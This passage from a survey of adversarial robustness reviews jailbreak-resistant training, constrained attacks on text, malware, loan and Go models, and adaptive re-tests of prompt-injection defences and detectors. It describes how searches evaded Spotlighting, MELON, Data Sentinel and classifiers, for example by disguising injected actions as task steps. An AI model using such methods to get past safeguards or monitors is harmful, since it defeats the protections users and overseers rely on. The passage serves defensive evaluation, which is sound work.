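These shortcuts can weaken the defence because the model learns to resist only the suffixes that a short search finds. Using one-step attacks to train image models can also weaken their defence.

### Training in embedding space

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the token search by attacking the embeddings during training. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request x. Ten gradient steps make a chosen harmful reply ŷ as likely as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to lower

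log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ)

where y is a refusal. This makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely, while ordinary conversations in the training data help the model stay useful. Each example takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer than R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving over the whole training at 299 times.

The changes were at most 5% to 10% as long as a typical embedding, which is probably too short to reach another token's embedding. The model therefore never trained on real token swaps, yet it became more robust to them. Against models built from Mistral 7B, the PAIR attack, in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% of the time after R2D2. A variant of CAT stopped every attack tried on the small model Phi-3, but the test used only 40 requests, so the attacks' true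 success rate could still be as high as 7%. Fine-tuning one model in the same way but without attacks gave no protection.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. It proves an upper limit on the error that an adversarial suffix can cause in a simplified model that solves linear regression problems. Training against larger embedding changes lowers this limit. Real chat models are far more complicated, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

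Training on a narrow set of requests can also teach a model to recognise their style. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were direct commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model often refused direct commands but accepted politer versions, whether or not the request was harmful. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

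Hu and colleagues argue that covering the range of prompts people might write is a separate problem from finding the worst change to a given prompt. CAT searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but the training set contains only a small part of that range. They therefore used a diffusion language model to write prompts that could have led to a given harmful reply. For each of 100 forbidden behaviours they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran CAT on those. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

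The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. LAT changes the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings, and MixAT combines GCG suffixes with embedding attacks. The last column shows how many requests the model answered in a test of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
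|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT nearly eliminates GCG's success but hardly reduces the success of prompts written by the diffusion model. Training on those prompts without the embedding attacks lowers their success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeds 88% of the time. DAT therefore needs both the prompts and the embedding attacks. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the combined success rate of the five attacks from 100% to 18%.

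All the defended models in the table refuse more harmless requests than the standard model, though their scores on general knowledge tests barely change. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) have since proposed giving more weight to the hardest examples during embedding-space training, but this does not address the narrow range of training prompts.

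DAT's results may also overstate its robustness. The same diffusion method generated both its training prompts and the strongest attack in the test, although the two sets of prompts covered different lists of requests. None of the five attacks was designed specifically against DAT, so its true vulnerability could be well above 36%.

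## Experiments with constraints of meaning and validity

An attacker can send a chatbot any string of tokens, but many other attackers must preserve some property of the input. An altered film review must keep its meaning, altered malware must still run, and the fields of an altered loan application must agree with one another. PGD depends on moving each altered input back into the set of allowed inputs, but no program can do this for the set of all sentences with a given meaning. Attackers and defenders therefore use a proxy, such as a similarity score or a set of tests. The model looks weaker than it is if the proxy accepts inputs that break the real constraint, and stronger than it is if the proxy rejects valid inputs or makes them hard to find.

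### Synonyms that change the meaning

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. The attacker sees only the model's answers and confidence scores. The attack works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall.
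2. For the top word, list up to 50 replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to its own. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.)
3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech, and those that a second model, a sentence encoder, scores as changing the whole sentence too much.
4. If any remaining replacement changes the classifier's answer, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

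TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% on long film reviews by changing about 6% of the words. On four other classification tasks, accuracy fell from 86–98% to 7–19%. Jin and colleagues also asked people to compare the altered texts with the originals, and concluded that the two were similar.

Two sentences that differ by only a few words can mean different things. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that an attack's changes preserved the meaning. They proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". According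 to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. When people were asked which sentences a computer had altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but made its checks stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, based on further human ratings, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. In the last two tasks in the table, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

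| Task | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, stricter checks | Attack success, original checks | Attack success, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
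| Inference (MultiNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold made the most difference. Without it, the attack success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, while dropping the grammar check added less than 2 percentage points.

The choice of constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested a better search. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the single-sentence reviews under the same constraints. GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's loose checks and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Tightening the constraints lowered each search's success rate by about 80 percentage points, far more than the difference between the searches.

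Most of TextFooler's apparent success against BERT therefore came from texts that should not have counted as adversarial examples. The attacks that still succeed under the stricter checks reveal real errors in BERT. For example, BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive after the attack changed "film" to "films". The low success rates don't establish that BERT is robust to every change that keeps the meaning, because a threshold of 0.98 probably rejects many sound paraphrases, and both searches could only swap individual words. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the synonym attacks of the time.

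From the same 9,595 reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version produced 825. Adding either set to BERT's training data did not significantly change the model's robustness.

### Images outside the pixel budget

For images, the usual limit on pixel changes is a proxy for requiring that the picture still look the same. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it is a poor proxy. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from a photograph can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged, and shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large distance.

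If a 32 by 32 colour image shows a white square of 16 by 16 pixels on a black background, moving the square one pixel to the right turns 16 pixels black and 16 white. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by their full range, and the ℓ2 length of the change is √96, or about 9.8. The usual budget of 8/255 per colour value allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

Other constraint sets match human perception better but have their own difficulties. A rotation or a change of tint depends on only one or a few numbers, so an attacker can try many angles or shades without using gradients. A perceptual distance compares the activations that two images produce inside a separate network, so an attacker can look for images that fool both that network and the classifier. Edits made with a generative model can look natural, but the edited picture may no longer show the original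 object, so a person has to check the labels.

Training against one kind of change gives at best partial protection against another, as the ℓ2 attacks on ℓ∞-trained networks showed. Rotations and shifts fall much further outside the training budget than those ℓ2 changes. Ordinary rearrangements of a scene can also cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

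### Malware that must still run

A malware detector usually works on a list of features extracted from a program. PGD can find a list that the detector accepts, but there may be no program with those features, and no formula converts a list back into a program. An attacker therefore has to change the program itself and then see which features result. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) calls the set of feature lists the feature space and the set of real programs the problem space.

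Those changes have side effects. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature in an app and flags the app as malware if the total is positive. The app scores 2.5, and the attacker wants to add a harmless-looking feature with a weight of −2. The code that contains this feature also contains another with a weight of +0.8, so the score falls only to 1.3. The attacker then adds a second piece of code, which contains a wanted feature with a weight of −1.5 and an unplanned one with a weight of −0.3. This brings the score to −0.5, and the app passes. The gradient shows which combination of feature changes would lower the score fastest, but the attacker can only add working pieces of code, and these rarely produce exactly that combination.

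Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs such an attack should state four things:

- which changes a program can make automatically;
- which behaviour must stay the same;
- how the result can look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, the attack must survive.

Earlier attacks often failed to meet one of these constraints. One attack only added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions, so a defender could undo it by deleting permissions the app never uses. No method can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues use passing the same set of automated tests as a proxy.

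Their own attack transplants working code from one app into another. On a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded the detector DREBIN and a version of DREBIN hardened against attacks, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also found that a cap on the number of changed features, the malware equivalent of a pixel budget, matters less for this kind of attack. *DroidBreaker* (2026) continues the research on functional attacks against Android detectors.

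### A loan record whose fields must agree

Many of the constraints on financial records are formulas, so a program can check them exactly. Finding a valid record that fools the model is still difficult. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, used data from the lender Lending Club, in which the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

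I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Suppose a model rejects loan applications with a risk score above zero. An application for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14 and scores 0.25. Every $100 of loan adds 0.02 to the score, and every $10 of instalment adds 0.06. An attacker who follows the gradient lowers both fields, for example the amount by $500 and the instalment by $50.

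| Stage | Amount | Instalment | Valid? | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $10,000 | $332.14 | Yes | 0.25 |
| After one gradient step | $9,500 | $282.14 | No | −0.15 |
| After repair | $9,500 | $315.54 | Yes | 0.05 |
| After a second step and repair | $9,000 | $298.93 | Yes | −0.15 |

The first step fools the model, but the lender's software would reject the record because $282.14 is not the instalment on a $9,500 loan. Repairing the record means recalculating the instalment from the other fields. This reverses two thirds of the instalment's decrease, and the model rejects the application again. An attacker who repairs the record only at the end therefore fails, while one who repairs it after every step can see that more change is needed and succeeds by asking for $9,000.

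Simonetto and colleagues attacked one neural network that screened loans and another that detected botnets, groups of hijacked computers, from their network traffic. When they ignored validity, PGD fooled the loan network on 22% of records and the botnet network on every record, but none of the altered records was valid. They then used a solver to search for a valid record near each PGD result, but this produced none that fooled either network. Their next attack subtracted a penalty from the loss for each broken constraint. In the example above, the penalty after the first gradient step would be the gap between the two instalments, $33.40. This attack succeeded on 9.85% of loan records and no botnet records.

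An evolutionary search without gradients succeeded on 97.5% of the loans and all the botnet records. It starts with many copies of the original valid record, then mixes and randomly alters them. In each generation it keeps the records that do best on three measures: how close the model is to the wrong answer, how little the record has changed, and how nearly it satisfies the constraints. Testing with PGD alone would have made both networks seem perfectly robust.

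*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient attack by repairing the record after each step, halving the step size when progress stalls, and starting from both the original record and a random one. The full attack, CAA, runs this quick method first, then uses the evolutionary search on the records where the gradient attack failed. The table gives the accuracy of five kinds of neural network on bad loans and botnet traffic, the records an attacker would want to alter.

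| Network | Loans, no attack | Loans, older gradient attack | Loans, new gradient attack | Loans, CAA | Botnets, no attack | Botnets, new gradient attack | Botnets, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
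| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The older gradient attack, a penalty method like the one from 2021, did not lower the accuracy of the loan networks, even though four of them turned out to have almost no robustness. On the loan dataset, the new gradient attack reduced TabNet's accuracy to 6.3% when it repaired records during the search, but only to 30.4% when it did not. On phishing links and hospital records, where the constraints are simpler, leaving out the repair made almost no difference.

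Adversarial training greatly helps some of these networks but makes others much less accurate. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a comparison of more than 200 models, reports that the training raised TabTransformer's accuracy on attacked loans from 7.9% to 70.3% and also improved its accuracy on unaltered loans. However, STG's accuracy on unaltered loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell to zero.

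Newer models for tables remain vulnerable. TabPFNv2 and TabICL learn a task from example records supplied with each query, without retraining. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found that CAA reduced their accuracy on the loan data to 8.5% and 10.2%, respectively. Gradually replacing the supplied examples with attacked ones raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% in one case, but the best adversarially trained conventional network reached 81.5%.

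All these figures depend on the list of constraints. For the loan data, the permitted range of each field is the range in the training records, so the attack cannot use a genuine value outside that range. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) learns the constraints from data. This makes testing possible where nobody has written the rules down, but a pattern in past records is not always a rule that an attacker has to obey.

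### Legal moves in Go

In the board game Go, validity is easy to judge because a move is either legal or not. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

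The first attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The game then ended, and under the computer rules used, those stones cost KataGo the points for the territory. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

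The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and found a different weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level well beyond the best human players. It won 72% of games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Expert players learned the attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

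In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started some of the program's training games from hand-made positions containing rings. For the second, the team ran nine rounds of adversarial training, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design.

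| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
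| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find these variations much alike and equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop each one separately.

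The defences did make attacks harder. The version of KataGo with hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and the nine-round version became difficult to beat when it searched deeply. But the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the nine-round defender. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, and suggest that faster ways of finding them would help.

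Restricting attackers to legal moves gave KataGo little protection. A trade-off between ordinary skill and robustness cannot explain this weakness, since a perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process is the cause, because KataGo plays only against itself and may never face positions that require it to handle rings of stones correctly.

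### The dispute over small budgets

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and can only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes nobody could see, and did not find one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers who want to see the fight won't mind. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and the cars must be able to handle missing signs anyway.

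They want researchers to start with what a particular attacker must preserve. An attacker may need to preserve the content of one video, a generally normal appearance, a malicious program's ability to work, or nothing. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues defends small budgets only as a minimum test. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible because a designer can use a small budget to expose weak defences without claiming that a network that passes is secure.

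In the synonym experiments, the same search on the same BERT models succeeded 93% or 5% of the time, depending on where the testers set two thresholds. This is another argument for norms, because anyone can check whether an image is within 8/255 of the original. But robustness can be hard to measure even with an exact constraint, as the re-tests of image defences showed.

The minimum-test argument also depends on the attacker being able to make every change within the budget. This is reasonable for pixels, but most small changes to a loan record are invalid. A plain norm budget is not a reliable minimum test for tabular data, because a network could fail on invalid records that its software would reject and still classify the valid ones correctly. *TabularBench* found that, for ordinarily trained networks, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints did not predict robustness to attacks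 that respected them.

### When validity protects a model

An attack's success rate can be low because the constraint rules out the inputs that would fool the model, for example when the model relies on features that the attacker cannot change. It can also be low because the search missed valid inputs that would fool the model, which leaves the model vulnerable. Testers have to vary the search to distinguish these cases.

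Five networks were tested on botnet data with 756 features, 324 of which attackers cannot alter, and 360 relationships that valid examples must satisfy. All five resisted the gradient attack, but evolutionary search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy under the same search, then fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues ran it ten times as long. TabTransformer and STG did not lose a percentage point under the longer search. When the permitted change was made ten times as large, STG kept its 95.3% accuracy, while TabTransformer fell to 86.5%. These two networks may depend mostly on features that attackers cannot alter, which would be a real defence, but nobody has proved that no valid adversarial example exists.

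The reported robustness of the malware networks in *TabularBench* deserves more suspicion. All five kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under CAA without adversarial training, and *TabularBench* describes them as completely robust. But with CAA's published settings, the evolutionary search creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 in total, while each file has 24,222 features. In the 2021 study, an earlier version of the same search fooled a random forest, a different kind of model, on 39.3% of malicious Windows files while obeying the constraints.

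Simonetto and colleagues tried to create protective constraints deliberately in 2021 by adding new features to the loan and botnet data. Each new feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and an attacker must keep it consistent with those two. The success rate of evolutionary search then fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnet records. But the new features don't rule out any changes to the original fields, because an attacker can make a change and then recalculate the new features, just as the loan attacker recalculated the instalment. The search they tested had to find matching values by trial and error, so part of the improvement may disappear against an attack that recalculates them after each change.

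## Re-testing the defences of language models

Most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have failed when other researchers attacked them with knowledge of how they work. In the largest re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), such adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. Some defences from 2026 faced adaptive attacks before publication, and a few kept the success rate below 10%, but these figures come mostly from the designers.

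### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Designers had usually tested their defences on static attack sets, or had run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues also used well-known methods, but they fitted each one to the defence and gave it much more computation. All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Send them to the defended system and score the results.
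3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use those to decide what to try next.

Gradients can guide the search for an attack, as in GCG, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used them against only one defence. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on the same example, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour outputs that scored above average.

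The evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts instead of updating weights. A language model reads some of these attempts, along with the target's responses, and writes new variations. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not distinguish near misses from other failures. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. Finally, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, watching the target's reasoning and tool calls as they worked.

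The study defines three levels of access. The gradient attack has white-box access. Some black-box attackers see the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and the reinforcement-learning attack used these in its scores. Other black-box attackers see only the output. The human attackers worked from the output alone, while the search attack also received the confidence scores of any detector it faced.

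### How the twelve defences failed

Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. When Nasr and colleagues added Spotlighting to a model already trained to resist injections, the fixed attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded in 1% of scenarios, while their search succeeded in 99%. Search also succeeded at least 95% of the time against sandwiching on most models. Both defences emphasise the user's task, so the search found attacks that presented the attacker's action as a step the task required. A third defence, RPO, uses gradients to find text that makes the model refuse known jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

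Three other defences train the model on known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for data, while circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful text. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, and the search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against circuit breakers and StruQ, in the latter case mostly by imitating instructions from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image networks trained on fixed or weak attacks.

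An earlier attack had already shown how narrow the original test of circuit breakers was. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate by making only three changes to the designers' own embedding attack, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks and rebuilds another defence based on internal activations.

Detectors are separate classifiers that look for signs of an attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents. Two of the detectors already blocked so much that the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks.

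The last two defences rely on a check hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The reinforcement-learning attack got around this by redefining the user's task rather than telling the model to abandon it, so the detector still repeated the key. The attack could then make the protected model sort messages into spam and normal, with over 80% accuracy, when the user had asked whether their tone was positive or negative.

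MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection. Nasr and colleagues' automated search for injections got past MELON 76% of the time on one model, even without a description of the design, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When they gave the search a description, it wrote instructions that applied only to the user's original request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

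The table gives their AgentDojo results for two models from 2025. The second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
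| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence. A designer who tested a defence with that attack on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate, even if the defence did nothing.

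The defences Spotlighting and PIGuard did help GPT-5 Mini, lowering the search's success rate from 75% to just under 50%, a large difference for 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search to close most of this gap, but they did not run one.

People were the strongest attackers. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because it counts a success by any of up to several hundred participants, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

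Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attack exists, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not measure how much computation it takes to break each defence. The attacks did not necessarily need many queries, though: against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. The percentages cannot be used to rank all twelve defences, because the benchmarks differ. The researchers mostly attacked each defence alone, but when they combined MetaSecAlign with a second defence, the search still succeeded 64% to 99% of the time. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

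### Other re-tests and a common cause

Attacks on other defences, with different budgets, have had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before sending it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that the developer knows in advance, but no short program can recognise every harmful answer.

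*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven of the twelve defences on two small models. On one model, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Part of these increases may come from the choice of scenarios, since the static attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40 that were known to be vulnerable.

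The defences failed, according to He and colleagues, because all seven judge whether a retrieved text looks or behaves like an attack, and the attacker controls that text. An attacker can reword it until it no longer resembles an attack but still requests the same action. He and colleagues propose checking each action against the user's request, which the attacker cannot change.

### Defences that faced adaptive attacks from the start

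Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's request. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded both for succeeding and for using strategies that differ from its earlier ones. Without the second reward, it would tend to repeat one successful strategy. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, averaging 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. The most promising attack is probably to make a harmful action seem necessary for the user's task, as the search did against prompt sandwiching.

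Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, set out to repair MetaSecAlign. The team includes two of its designers and the researcher who built the search attack for *The Attacker Moves Second*. They found two faults in the original training. It used weak, fixed attacks, and its loss kept the model too close to the undefended version. For an input that contains an injection, that loss is

−log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β · log[π₀(y_w)/π₀(y_l)] )

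Here y_w is a reply that ignores the injection and y_l is one that follows it. The model in training gives these replies probabilities π, and the undefended model gives them π₀. The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in the odds.

Suppose the undefended model is 90 times as likely to give the obedient reply as the safe one, and training has made the two equally likely. With β = 1, the loss is already down to 0.011, so further training barely changes the model, even though it is still as likely to obey the injection as to ignore it. SecPO computes π₀ on the same input without the injection, where the undefended model might be 1,000 times as likely to give the safe reply. With the two replies equally likely after training, the loss would then be 6.9, so further training would continue to make the safe reply more likely.

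Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B on the strongest of 240 attack attempts against the model at that stage of training, instead of on fixed attacks. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the search attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for MetaSecAlign. The highest success rate among three kinds of adaptive attack was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for MetaSecAlign. The model performed about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary ability.

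This is strong evidence that the training helps, because this attack broke the previous version. But the main tests exclude attacks that use gradients, which attackers can compute because Chen and colleagues have published the model's weights. They also report better resistance to GCG, a gradient-based attack, though nobody has shown that GCG is the best white-box attack on this model.

Some tests described as adaptive are much smaller. *MINE* (2026) tests a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents against one attack written for the paper, which hides instructions at both ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) used 30 scenarios with a budget of ten, and none of 12 attempts to authorise a forbidden action succeeded. Twelve failures are compatible with a true success rate as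 high as 22%, although the defence also has a proof covering this kind of action. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of agents that browse the web as limited in scope.

Defences outside the model have also had few adaptive tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that the evidence for CaMeL and similar systems comes mostly from static attack sets. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules. It lowered the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one attack template, so it is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a determined attacker. Rules in program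 code should still be harder to bypass than a classifier, because the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit.

### A stronger attacker changes the result

By mid-2025, fixed prompt injections no longer worked on leading models, and by autumn 2026 texts from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the problem was solved. They created 100 tasks in which the attacker tries to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. These tasks show whether the model obeys instructions in data, even when it has no reason to suspect harm.

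The attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams that share notes and their best attempts. Together they can query the target 320 times. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack against Gemini 4 Argon, they never succeeded within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded on 13% of tasks within 150 queries and on 34% within 320. Three leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, failed on 99% of tasks.

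Learning from one task to the next also helped the attacker. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded on 66% of tasks within 150 queries when it used a fixed list of strategies, and on 95% when it started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked. A real attacker can learn in the same way, but many tests don't let the attacker carry over what it learned from earlier tasks.

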